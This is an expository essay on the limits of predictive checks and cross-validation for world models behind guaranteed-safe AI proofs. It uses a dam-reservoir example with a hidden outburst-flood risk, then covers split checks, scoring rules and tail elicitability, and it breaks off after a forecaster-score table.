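# Why predictive checks and cross-validation miss rare events and unobserved regimes

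## Safety proofs, world models and the data behind them

Predictive checks and cross-validation are standard tests of a statistical model that compare its predictions with observations. They therefore reveal little about how well the model handles events too rare to appear in the record, or conditions under which nobody has taken measurements. This is acceptable in much of applied statistics, such as when a shop forecasts next week's sales and cares mostly about ordinary weeks. The weakness matters more in a branch of AI safety research that aims to prove mathematically that an AI system will stay within agreed limits. Such a proof holds for a model of the world, so its value in the actual world depends on how the model treats the worst outcomes, which are usually the ones with the least data.

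### The guaranteed-safe framework

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper whose authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, sets out this line of research. It uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for any approach that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification formally defines which effects are acceptable, often with a maximum probability of violation. The verifier is a procedure that proves or bounds the extent to which the system satisfies the specification when it acts in the world model.

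For a self-driving car, the specification might be a ranked set of traffic and collision rules, and the world model would describe the road, the weather, other road users and the car's own parts. Without a world model, a verifier can only prove statements about inputs and outputs, for instance that the software never commands a turn above a certain angle. Determining whether a given turn would injure somebody requires a model that connects commands to their consequences.

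The guarantee can be a proof that the system meets the specification for every input, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that converges on such a bound as computing time increases. All of these hold relative to the world model. In describing the projects it funds in this area, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) says a proof certificate concerns a controller "composed with a world model".

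Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that safety proofs depend on the world model. Their definition requires the model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. They also want the model to represent its own uncertainty and people to be able to audit it and monitor it in operation. The definition leaves open how anyone would establish that a model covers every relevant effect.

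Tests of an AI system support conclusions about its later behaviour only if the conditions of use resemble those of the test. Dalrymple and colleagues begin their case for safety proofs with this limit, and they advise developers to assume that conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations. A proof does not remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the world model is right, usually by comparing it with past data.

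The point would matter more if proofs became easier to produce. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Ammann describes the aims of the ARIA programme, which now puts most of its effort into tools that let AI agents write and check formal proofs very quickly, initially for cybersecurity. As that work scales up, she expects trust to rest increasingly on the specifications and surrounding assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. The world model is one of those assumptions.

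### Fitting a world model

Many world models are generative models. In *Bayesian workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and colleagues (2020) define a generative model as a joint probability distribution for all the data and parameters. In practice, a computer can run such a model forward to produce artificial data. Dalrymple and colleagues see promise in writing these models as probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that make random choices.

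A generative model has parameters, written θ, whose values nobody knows in advance. The modeller begins with a prior distribution p(θ), which expresses what is plausible before seeing the data y. The likelihood p(y | θ) is the probability of the data for a given parameter value. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior distribution, which gives most weight to values that were plausible beforehand and that make the data probable:

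$$p(\theta \mid y) \propto p(\theta)\, p(y \mid \theta)$$

To predict new data ỹ, the modeller averages the model's predictions over all parameter values, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(\tilde{y} \mid y) = \int p(\tilde{y} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta$$

A computer can easily approximate the average by drawing a value of θ from the posterior, simulating data with it, and repeating this many times. A world model's predictions must also depend on the AI's action.

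Averaging over the posterior gives wider predictions than a single best estimate of θ would, and these better reflect the uncertainty about θ. But the average includes only parameter values in the model. If none of them matches the true process, the model is misspecified, and the posterior spreads its weight over wrong values. More data then concentrates the posterior around the least wrong of these, so the predictions become more confident but remain wrong.

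A posterior predictive check simulates datasets from the posterior predictive distribution and compares them with the data used to fit the model, often through a summary such as the largest value. Cross-validation leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, and scores its predictions of the part left out.

### An AI that runs a reservoir

Suppose that an AI system opens and closes the gates of a dam, and that engineers have measured the water entering the reservoir every day for ten years, or 3,650 days. Ammann lists water operations among the possible applications of the ARIA programme. *Guidelines for Determining Flood Flow Frequency* (England, Cohn and colleagues, 2018), which US federal agencies use, accepts gauging records of ten years or more if data from the surrounding region or nearby sites supplement them.

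The engineers' world model treats the logarithm of each day's inflow as an independent draw from a normal distribution. The fitted model has a median inflow of 2 million cubic metres a day and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The specification requires the probability of water going over the top of the dam to be at most 0.1% in any year. The verifier proves that the AI always keeps enough empty space behind the dam, and enough gate capacity, to cope with a daily inflow of up to 20 million cubic metres. Under the fitted model, a larger inflow has a probability of about 2 in a million per day, or 0.08% per year, which is within the limit, so the proof succeeds.

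The valley has a feature that the model lacks. Upstream, a ridge of loose debris holds back a lake. On each day, with probability 1 in 10,000, this natural dam gives way and sends about 50 million cubic metres into the reservoir, more than the AI can handle whatever it does with the gates. A constant daily chance is a simplification (a real lake would need time to refill), but it keeps the arithmetic short:

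$$0.9999^{3650} \approx 0.69 \qquad\qquad 1 - 0.9999^{365} \approx 0.036$$

There is therefore a 69% chance that the ten years of data contain no such flood, yet the risk in any one year is 3.6%, 36 times the limit in the specification. Under the fitted model, the yearly chance of a 50-million day is roughly 2 in 100 million. Averaging over the parameters hardly changes that figure, because 3,650 observations leave little uncertainty about them, even though the model is wrong. The standard error of the mean log inflow is about 0.008.

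In the remaining 31% of cases, the record contains at least one outburst flood. Nobody would overlook it, because the largest ordinary day in ten years would bring only around 11 million cubic metres.

### What a check can miss

The natural dam is one kind of blind spot. There are at least two others, and they call for different remedies.

A tail event is a low-probability outcome of the same process that produces the ordinary data. Rain and snowmelt might one day bring 15 million cubic metres into the reservoir, more than on any day in the record. The fitted model expects such a day about once in a century. Nobody knows whether that is right, and the 3,650 ordinary days inform the estimate only through the assumed shape of the distribution. A distribution with a slightly fatter tail could match the same days about as well and make the flood two or three times as likely. The two distributions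 differ even more for rarer floods, which are the ones dam owners need figures for. According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the Bureau of Reclamation, which owns about 370 dams and dikes in the western United States, needs estimates for floods with yearly probabilities from 1 in 10,000 down to 1 in 100 million.

An unobserved regime is a set of conditions for which there are no data and in which a different process may operate. Hydrologists have long separated floods by cause. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Mixed-Population Frequency Analysis* (1982) gives a procedure for separating yearly peak flows caused by hurricanes from the rest, which can also be used to separate rainfall floods from snowmelt floods. The procedure needs floods of both kinds in the record, so it cannot be used to analyse hurricane floods on a river that no hurricane reached during the years of measurement.

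The natural dam is one such case. The fitted model gives a probability for a 50-million day, but it extrapolates that number from rain and snowmelt, neither of which causes the flood in question. The guidelines by England and colleagues do not cover watersheds like this, where the analyst must consider "unusual events, such as dam failures".

An AI system may also create a new regime by its presence. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles if conditions stay the same. The estimate may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them.

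The last kind of outcome these checks miss is one that the model cannot represent at all. On 3 October 2023 a lake behind a glacial moraine burst in Sikkim, in the Indian Himalaya, and the flood destroyed the Teesta III hydropower dam downstream. *The Sikkim flood of October 2023* traces the flood to 14.7 million cubic metres of frozen debris that fell into the lake. The impact raised a wave about 20 metres high, which breached the moraine and released some 50 million cubic metres of water. The flood eroded about 270 million cubic metres of sediment as it moved down the valley, and the sediment overwhelmed hydropower plants along the river.

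A model whose only variable is cubic metres of water per day cannot assign any probability, even a low one, to debris burying the turbines and gates. A specification written in terms of the water level cannot describe that event either. Longer records help with tail events, and with unobserved regimes once they have occurred. But a thousand more years of inflow data would not reveal the missing sediment variable if the gauges measured only water, so somebody has to think of it.

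Models that a neural network learns from experience can also have this defect, and it is harder to see in them. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the models that robots and other agents use to predict the results of their actions. It notes that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that the agent needs to choose a safe action. Learning to predict reward does not require a network to keep such a variable. The survey concludes that predictive accuracy alone cannot show that a world model is safe.

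A real disaster can fall under more than one heading. The Sikkim flood came from a process outside the river's ordinary behaviour, and it did its damage through material that a water-only model leaves out.

### The argument

The case against relying on such checks has three premises:

1. Predictive checks and cross-validation compare a model with data.
2. The catastrophes that matter for safety are missing from the data.
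3. A safety proof depends on what the model implies about those catastrophes.

If all three hold, a model can pass its checks and give little support to a proof that rests on it.

If the reservoir's ten-year record contains no outburst flood, the recorded inflows are a sample from exactly the distribution the engineers assumed. Every check on those inflows will pass, apart from the occasional false alarm, just as it would if there were no lake upstream. Gelman and colleagues advise analysts to look for "severe tests", meaning checks that would probably fail if the model gave misleading answers to the questions that matter most. Such tests need data in which the model's error would show, so the engineers cannot run one with only a flood-free record from this one river.

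The premise that catastrophes are missing from the data is the least secure of the three, because it depends on which data one counts. England and colleagues use written accounts of old floods and the traces that floods leave in sediment and on trees. In one of their worked examples, on the American River in California, this evidence extends the flood record back to the year 650. Data from other valleys with natural dams might help in a similar way. The premise is also weaker than it looks for tail events, since ordinary and extreme days come from one process and may share some of its features.

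How much a proof depends on catastrophes varies with the specification. A limit on the average amount of water the AI wastes would depend on ordinary days, and ten years of data would test the model well for this. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per year on the probability that the dam overflows depends on events that a ten-year record will usually not contain. A more cautious world model can also reduce this dependence. If the verifier had to assume that 50 million cubic metres could flow in on any day, the proof would no longer depend on the probability of a flood that size, though the AI might have to keep the reservoir half empty.

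There are also reasons other than data for trusting a model. Scientists had described the Sikkim lake as hazardous before it burst. A survey of the valley above the reservoir would find the ridge of debris and the lake behind it, regardless of what the inflow record contained.

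## Posterior predictive checks

To run a posterior predictive check, the reservoir engineers would use their inflow model to simulate thousands of ten-year records, then see whether the real record looked unusual among them.

### The procedure

The analyst first chooses a test quantity T, a number that summarises a whole dataset, such as its average or its largest value. The check then has four steps:

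1. Draw a value of θ from the posterior distribution.
2. Use that θ to simulate a replicated dataset, written y^rep, of the same size as the real dataset y.
3. Calculate T for the replicated dataset.
4. Repeat many times, and compare the simulated values of T with the value for the real data.

The comparison can be a graph or a single number, the posterior predictive p-value:

$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y) \mid y\big)$$

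The estimate of this p-value is the share of replicated datasets in which T is at least as large as in the real data. If 30 of 1,000 simulated inflow records have a maximum at least as large as the real record's, the estimated p-value for the maximum is 0.03.

Gelman and Shalizi (2011), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, explain how to interpret the p-value when a large T indicates a poor fit. A very low p-value means that data like these would be very improbable if the model were true. A high p-value means only that the observed T would be unsurprising under the model. Whether it also supports the model depends on how likely a high p-value would have been if the model were false.

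### Choosing the test quantity

A model can pass a check with one test statistic T and fail with another on the same data. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 draws from a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped like the normal but produces extreme values more often. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is about 1.29. The analyst wrongly assumes the draws are normal and estimates the mean and standard deviation from them.

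The p-value is close to 0.5 whether T is the mean or the standard deviation. The normal model has a parameter for each, and fitting sets both to match the data, so these two checks were very unlikely to fail.

Checking the maximum gives a different result. The largest of 1,000 draws is typically about 4.1 from the fitted normal distribution and about 6.4 from the Student-t distribution. A maximum of 6.4 has a p-value of roughly 0.0004. The p-value varies between samples, but it is below 0.05 in about 85% of Student-t samples.

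Gelman and colleagues say there is no general way to choose the checks, so they recommend looking for severe ones. At the reservoir, the safety proof depends on how often the inflow exceeds 20 million cubic metres a day, so the obvious T is the number of such days. A flood-free record contains none, and neither do more than 99% of the ten-year records simulated from the fitted model, so the model passes.

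This check addresses the right question, but it is not severe. Even with the lake upstream, 69% of ten-year records would contain no such day, so a dangerously wrong model would usually pass.

The engineers could lower the threshold to get more information. Under the fitted model, about ten days in ten years should exceed 8 million cubic metres. If the record held thirty, they would know that the model understates how often large ordinary floods occur. But rain and snowmelt cause those days, so counting them gives no evidence about the ridge of debris.

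Gelman and Shalizi suggest designing T to detect a particular error that would undermine a particular inference. This works best when the analyst already suspects the error. The maximum is a useful default for unsuspected errors because any unusually large event in the record will affect it, whatever its cause.

### Using the data twice

An ordinary posterior predictive check uses the same data to fit the model and to test it. This tends to make its p-values conservative, meaning they cluster around 0.5 and seldom come near 0 or 1. A false model can then look acceptable.

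The effect is easiest to see in a normal model with unknown mean μ and known standard deviation σ. With n observations, average ȳ, and a prior that favours no value of μ, the posterior for μ is centred on ȳ. The average of a replicated dataset is therefore centred on ȳ too:

$$\mu \mid y \sim N\!\left(\bar y,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\right) \qquad\qquad \bar y^{\text{rep}} \mid y \sim N\!\left(\bar y,\ \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\right)$$

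If T is the average, half of the replicated values lie above the observed one, so the p-value is exactly 0.5 for any data. In *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019) work through a version with an informative prior, where the p-value tends to 0.5 as the data accumulate. The same limit holds even if the data come from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean. They chose the average because the algebra is exact, and they note that the maximum would reveal the misfit.

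The harm from double use depends on how closely T follows the fitted parameters. If T is perfectly correlated with them, the p-value tends to 0.5 whether or not the model is true. If T is independent of them, the p-value is calibrated, so a true model gives a value below 0.05 in 5% of datasets, and likewise for other thresholds. Analysts often cannot tell where a given T lies between these extremes. In the Student-t example, the maximum is a good choice for T partly because one extreme draw among 1,000 barely changes the fitted standard deviation.

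Some statisticians have tried to correct the p-value by simulating how it would vary and rescaling it accordingly. Moran and colleagues show that this can restore calibration without making the check better at detecting a false model. In their example, the rescaled p-value has the same distribution whether the data are normal or Cauchy.

### Split and holdout checks

The more direct repair is to test the model on data that played no part in fitting it. Li and Huggins (2022), in *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks*, and Moran and colleagues arrived independently at nearly the same method. Moran and colleagues call it a holdout predictive check, and Li and Huggins call it a single split predictive check. The analyst fits the model to one part of the data, y^obs, and compares simulations with the other part, y^new:

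$$p = \Pr\big(T(y^{\text{rep}}) \ge T(y^{\text{new}}) \mid y^{\text{obs}}, y^{\text{new}}\big)$$

Cross-validation also holds data back, though it usually produces a score for comparing models, whereas this check concerns the adequacy of one model.

Both papers prove that the new p-value is calibrated in large samples if T is approximately normal, as averages usually are. The maximum does not meet this condition, so the theorems do not cover a holdout check on the largest inflow, though engineers can still run one.

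In the normal-Cauchy example, the holdout check detects the misfit even when T is the average. Under the normal model, the averages of two large samples should be close together. But the average of any number of Cauchy draws is as scattered as a single draw, so the two averages differ by far more than expected under that model. As the sample grows, the probability of rejecting the normal model approaches one.

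Moran and colleagues also tested the method on overfitting, where a model fits the noise in its data. They fitted a regression with 100 coefficients to 50 observations and varied how tightly the prior held the coefficients near zero. As they loosened the prior, the model overfitted badly and the holdout p-value fell towards zero, but the ordinary p-value stayed near 0.5. They report the same contrast for a model of the topics in *New York Times* articles.

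Li and Huggins found that if the model can match the average value of T, a single split check's chance of rejecting a false model may level off below one, however much data there is. They therefore propose a divided check, which cuts the data into many blocks, runs a split check in each, and tests whether the resulting p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

One simulation fitted a Poisson model, which forces the variance of a count to equal its mean, to counts whose variance was about 200 times their mean. With the average as the test quantity T, the ordinary check almost never rejected the model. The single split rejected it about 90% of the time, and the divided check rejected it nearly always in large samples. Changing only T, to the average of the squared counts, made the ordinary check reject the model nearly every time in large samples too.

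Their results on real data are more mixed. In 1882 the astronomer Simon Newcomb measured how long light took to travel 7,442 metres. A normal model fits his 66 measurements poorly, because a few of them are far too low. The table gives Li and Huggins's two-sided p-values, for which only values near zero indicate misfit.

| Test quantity | Ordinary check | Single split | Divided check |
|---|---|---|---|
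| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.592 |
| Mean | 0.996 | 0.608 | 0.533 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | 0.000 | 0.239 |

The ordinary check and the single split both give a low p-value for the 5th percentile, and each detects one other problem that the other misses. The divided check detects no problems because its blocks are too small with only 66 measurements.

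The result of a predictive check can depend on how time-ordered data are split. Li and Huggins modelled the delays of 327,346 flights that left New York in 2013, using a test quantity based on the average delay. The ordinary check gave a p-value of 0.13, and holding out flights from throughout the year gave 0.63, so the model appeared to describe the year reasonably well. When they fitted the model to the earlier half of the data and tested it on the later half, the p-value was 0.000, which showed that it predicted the later flights badly.

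The split by time is the most relevant of these for a safety proof, because the proof concerns the future. It can reveal a change in conditions only if the change happened during the measurement period. Moran and colleagues assume that the new data are drawn independently from the same population as the old. A river that changes after the last measurement breaks that assumption.

Splitting the data also makes rare events easier to miss. Suppose the engineers fit the inflow model to five years of data and check the maximum in the other five. If an outburst flood falls in the held-out half, which has a probability of about 17%, the model will fail the check. If it falls in the fitted half, the held-out maximum will look normal and the model will pass. The ordinary check uses all ten years, so it would expose a flood in either half, which has a probability of 31%. Using the data twice does no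 harm here, because with one 50-million day among 3,650, the ordinary p-value for the maximum would still be about 3 in 10 million.

### Visual checks

Gelman and Shalizi recommend graphs over p-values in practice because a graph can show how the data and the simulations differ. Graphs can also mislead, and *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow* (Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) offers guidance on avoiding this.

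Their main point is that a plot of a distribution is itself a model of the data and may fit badly. They took values from a normal distribution and replaced about a fifth of them with exactly 1. A density plot, which smooths the data into a curve, turned this spike into a gentle bump. An analyst comparing such curves for real and simulated data could easily miss the spike.

Säilynoja and colleagues propose that plotting software should automatically test whether a plot represents the data well. The software would convert each observation into the proportion of the plotted distribution that lies below it. If the plot represents the data well, these proportions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The same test applies to a model's predictions. To avoid using the data twice, they compute the proportion for each observation from a fit that leaves that observation out.

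For many purposes they prefer the quantile dot plot, which shows a distribution as, say, 100 dots that each stand for 1% of the data. It handles spikes and sharp edges well, and a reader can estimate a tail probability by counting dots. However, it would be a poor way to look for an outburst flood, because with 3,650 days each dot stands for about 36 of them, and a single extreme day might not show up in the plot.

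Säilynoja and colleagues say that long tails need separate treatment. In an example with counts of cockroaches trapped in city apartments, they suggest estimating how quickly the tail of large counts falls away in the data and in the simulations. The two estimates need not agree exactly, because uncertainty about the parameters usually gives the simulations a somewhat heavier tail. This would be a reasonable way to examine ordinary floods at the reservoir. Säilynoja and colleagues also warn that no general check, visual or numerical, will reveal every aspect of a model's predictive abilities.

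### A record without the flood

All these methods assume that the model's error has left some mark on the data. In a flood-free record from the reservoir it has left none, because the recorded inflows follow exactly the distribution that the engineers assumed. For any test quantity T and any threshold c, therefore,

$$\Pr\big(T(y) > c \mid \text{lake, no outburst in the record}\big) = \Pr\big(T(y) > c \mid \text{no lake}\big)$$

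The posterior distribution depends on the lake only through the data, so the replicated datasets also have the same distribution with or without the lake, and therefore so does every p-value.

Moran and colleagues mention a trivial case in which T is the same number for every dataset, so the check cannot expose any misfit. When a flood-free record is the only evidence, the maximum, the standard deviation and every other function of the inflows are just as useless for finding the lake. Splitting the record doesn't help, because both parts are flood-free, and neither does plotting it, because the plot shows only ordinary days.

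The equality is exact because the example assumes the lake has no effect on ordinary inflow. A real lake would hold back some water as it filled, and careful measurements might show this. The engineers could also record something other than inflow. Either way, they would be adding information about the valley, not choosing a better T for the record they have. How long a record they would need to see an outburst is a question of sample size, which applies to any test.

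### The defenders' reply

In fairness, these checks were never meant to certify a model far beyond its data. Gelman and Shalizi assume that every model in their field, social science, is false, and that enough data would prove it. The purpose of checking is to learn how a particular model fails in order to improve it.

They used the method this way in their own work on American voting. They first modelled the relation between income and voting as equally strong in every state. Graphs of the survey responses against the fitted curves showed that its strength differed between states, so they let it vary in the model. They then found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The check could reveal the first model's misfit because it was present in the survey data.

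These checks can also discredit a model before anybody has an alternative, which matters for safety. Gelman and Shalizi compare this with physics at the start of the twentieth century, when several experimental results showed problems with Newton's theory before relativity and quantum mechanics existed to replace it. If the reservoir's record included an outburst flood, the engineers would learn that their model was wrong even if nobody had seen the ridge up the valley.

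Gelman and Shalizi hold that when severe tests find no error, inferences about the aspects of the world they tested become more credible. This added credibility does not extend to aspects the tests could not reach. They add that no model is safe from criticism even if it passes all possible checks, partly because modern models contain many unobserved quantities that the data may not determine.

Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026) take a similar view in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*. They review methods for models that a computer can run forward but whose likelihood is too hard to calculate, as may be true of a detailed world model. They value posterior predictive checks as one of the few diagnostics that can reveal a faulty simulator, but say that passing them is not sufficient validation. A failed check also doesn't show whether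 the fault lies in the simulator or in the computation of the posterior.

So there is little real disagreement about extrapolation. Gelman and Shalizi ask only that a model resemble its source closely enough "in the respects which matter to us". For the proof about the dam, that means the probability of an inflow above 20 million cubic metres. An engineer who cites a passed check to support that proof also has to show that the check would probably have failed if the model's value for this probability were wrong.

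## Cross-validation and scoring rules

If the reservoir engineers compare models by cross-validation, a model with the right probability for an outburst flood will score better on average than a model with the wrong one. But the difference is so small that the wrong model will usually score better on ten years of inflows.

### The log score

The usual score in Bayesian work is the logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to what happened. The expected log predictive density, or elpd, is the average total score that a model would obtain on n new observations:

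$$\text{elpd} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \int p_t(\tilde y_i)\, \log p(\tilde y_i \mid y)\, d\tilde y_i$$

Here p_t is the true distribution of the new data, which nobody knows. Leave-one-out cross-validation gets round this by treating each existing observation in turn as if it were new. If y₋ᵢ stands for all the data except the i-th observation, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{elpd}}_{\text{loo}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

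Higher scores are better, and a score one nat higher means a density about 2.7 times as high. The engineers' fitted model scores about −0.7 for the logarithm of the inflow on an ordinary day, and would score about −21 on a day with an outburst flood.

Calculating the estimate exactly would mean fitting the model 3,650 times. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, fit it once and then reweight the posterior draws. Each draw of θ gets a weight proportional to 1/p(yᵢ | θ), which cancels the influence of the i-th observation. A few of these weights can be enormous and make the result unstable, so the method replaces the largest fifth with values from a smooth curve fitted to them. The analyst can also tell from the curve's shape when the approximation is unreliable. Yao and colleagues then combine models, choosing the model weights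 that give the mixture the best leave-one-out score.

### What counts as a new case

As the sample grows, under mild conditions, the average leave-one-out score approaches the expected score on new data from the same process. Leave-one-out scoring therefore assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, and no amount of past data can test that assumption.

A storm lasts several days, so a model that has Monday's and Wednesday's inflow can predict Tuesday's fairly well. Its leave-one-out score would exaggerate how well it predicts a storm that has not begun. Analysts can remove that advantage by holding out whole years instead of single observations.

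With records from thirty valleys, the engineers could leave out one valley at a time to estimate how well the model predicts a river it has no data from. This form of cross-validation has the best chance of exposing an unobserved regime, because if a natural dam burst in one valley while the gauges were running, the model fitted to the other twenty-nine would have to predict that flood.

Splitting the flight delays by date was a simple way to hold out later data. The engineers could also do this in steps, fitting the first five years and scoring the sixth, then fitting the first six and scoring the seventh, and so on. The stepwise version has the same limit, because only a change that began before the record ended can affect the scores.

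Both alternatives average over fewer cases, ten years or thirty valleys instead of 3,650 days, so the scores are noisier. In the reservoir example, the days are independent and the chance of a flood is constant, so leaving out days, years or the future gives nearly the same answer.

### Two models that differ only in the flood

Suppose the engineers compare two models that agree about ordinary days and about the size of an outburst flood. The first gives the flood its true probability of 1 in 10,000 per day, and the second gives it 1 in 1,000,000. Over a year, the first implies a 3.6% chance of a flood and the second about 0.04%. The 0.1% limit in the specification lies between the two.

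Everything the models agree on cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If q is the true daily probability and r the wrong one, the expected advantage of the true model is

$$q \log\frac{q}{r} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-r} \approx 0.00046 - 0.00010 = 0.00036 \text{ nats per day}$$

Over 3,650 days this comes to 1.3 nats. The standard error of the total is about 2.8, more than twice the advantage itself. The actual result depends only on how many floods the record contains:

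| Outburst floods in ten years | Probability | Advantage of the true model (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | −0.36 |
| One | 25% | +4.2 |
| Two or more | 5% | +8.8 or more |

In most records, then, the wrong model scores slightly better, because it assigns slightly more probability to what happens on each day without a flood.

The engineers could not detect this problem from the usual standard error. Analysts estimate it from how much the score difference varies from day to day, and in a flood-free record the difference between these two models is the same every day. The estimated standard error is therefore zero, although the true one is 2.8. If the score difference varied between ordinary days, the estimate would be larger but would still reflect only those days.

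A model that is right about everything except the median inflow, which it puts at 2.027 million cubic metres instead of 2 million, loses 0.00036 nats a day on the log score. This 1.4% error in the median lowers the score as much as a hundredfold error in the probability of the flood. An analyst who improves a model by following its score will therefore spend nearly all the effort on ordinary days.

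### Tail properties that no score can identify

The score gap between the two flood models is small but real, and enough data would reveal it. *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves a stronger limitation, that scoring functions cannot assess certain properties of a distribution's tail.

A property of a distribution is called elicitable if it is the unique best report under some score. The mean is elicitable because it is the single-number forecast with the lowest expected squared error. When a property is elicitable, a score can reward forecasters for reporting it honestly, and the property can be estimated by minimising an average score.

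Brehmer and Strokorb consider what they call max-functionals. A functional T assigns a number to each distribution, and a max-functional gives any mixture of two distributions the larger of their two numbers:

$$T\big(\lambda F_1 + (1-\lambda)F_0\big) = \max\big(T(F_0),\,T(F_1)\big) \quad \text{for every } \lambda \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

The largest possible value is an example. Suppose rain can bring at most 20 million cubic metres in a day, and an outburst flood can bring up to 60 million. The largest possible inflow is then 60 million whether floods make up half of all days or one day in a billion. Another example is the extreme value index, which measures how heavy a tail is. A mixture of two heavy-tailed distributions has the same index as the one with the heavier tail, however small that distribution's share of the mixture.

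No non-constant max-functional is elicitable, and the proof is short. Let F₀ be the distribution for rain alone, with largest value x₀ = 20, and F₁ the distribution for floods, with largest value x₁ = 60. Suppose some penalty S did make the correct value the unique best report, and write S̄(x, F) for its expected value when the report is x and outcomes follow F. For the mixture F_λ, which contains a share λ of floods,

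$$\bar S(x_0,F_\lambda)-\bar S(x_1,F_\lambda)=\lambda\big[\bar S(x_0,F_1)-\bar S(x_1,F_1)\big]+(1-\lambda)\big[\bar S(x_0,F_0)-\bar S(x_1,F_0)\big]$$

The first bracket is positive, because 60 is the best report when every day is a flood. The second is negative, because 20 is the best report when there are no floods. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the expression increases linearly from negative to positive, so at some λ in between it is zero and the two reports tie. But 60 is the correct answer for every λ above 0, and a unique best report cannot tie with another.

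The proof works because an expected score is an average, so an outcome's influence on it shrinks with the outcome's probability, whereas the largest possible value stays the same however unlikely it becomes. Brehmer and Strokorb also rule out the common workaround of calculating a quantity that isn't elicitable from others that are, as one can calculate the variance from the mean and the mean square. Under mild regularity conditions, no finite list of elicitable quantities determines a max-functional such as the extreme value index.

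Asking for a whole distribution instead of a single number does not solve the problem. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. With scores as penalties, so that lower is better, and G as the true distribution, this means

$$\bar S(G,G) \le \bar S(F,G) \quad \text{for every forecast } F$$

Now let F have a heavier tail than G, and let a forecaster mix a small share λ of F into G. Brehmer and Strokorb show that for any proper score

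$$\big|\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\big| \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\big(\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\big)$$

As λ shrinks, the right-hand side goes to zero, so the mixture's expected score approaches that of the truth. But if a max-functional is larger for F than for G, its value for the mixture equals its value for F whenever λ is above zero. Two forecasts can therefore have nearly equal expected scores and very different tails, whichever proper score the analyst picks.

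A Student-t distribution has an extreme value index of 0.2 with five degrees of freedom and 0.5 with two. If the true distribution has five and the forecaster mixes in one part in a million of the distribution with two, the forecast's index rises to 0.5, but its expected log score worsens by at most about a millionth of a nat per observation.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem implies that a nearly perfect score does not guarantee a nearly correct tail. Scores can still be useful for tails, because with enough data a strictly proper score, meaning one that only the true distribution minimises, will rank the true distribution above any particular rival.

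The theorem also assumes that mixtures of the candidate distributions are candidates too. If an analyst assumes that the tail belongs to a particular family, such as the Student-t distributions, they can estimate its index by optimising the log score. This estimate relies on the assumed family, because the score alone cannot determine the index.

A safety proof may not need to go as far into the tail as a max-functional does. In the Student-t example, the heavier component overtakes the other only at values with a probability of roughly 1 in 100 billion. Brehmer and Strokorb note that in applications people often want something less extreme, such as a high quantile, which is elicitable.

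The reservoir's specification depends on the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold, and this can be scored directly. If o is 1 when the inflow exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is the forecast probability, the Brier score is (p − o)². Its expected value splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p-o)^2\big] = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second part does not depend on the forecast, so the true probability q is the unique best report. The engineers' difficulty is therefore a shortage of data, which we examine in the calculation with two flood models and which is unrelated to the theorem.

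Changing the score does not remove that shortage. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, stress that strictly proper scores agree on the best forecast in theory but can rank models differently on finite data. The Brier score separates the two flood models less well than the log score does. Over ten years, the expected gap between the models is 0.30 standard errors under the Brier score and 0.47 under the log score.

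### The forecaster's dilemma

When ordinary days swamp the score, a natural response is to judge forecasts only on the extreme events that occurred, as often happens in public debate. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and the scientists were cleared only in 2015.

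Judging forecasters only on extreme outcomes rewards exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes, each from a normal distribution with its own mean μ and a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster knew μ and issued the correct distribution. A second did not know μ and issued the overall distribution of outcomes every time. A third, called the extremist, knew μ but added 2.5 to it, which is a large bias.

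They measured performance with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, a proper score that compares the forecast's cumulative distribution F with the outcome y at every value z:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
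| Correct | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Uninformed | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

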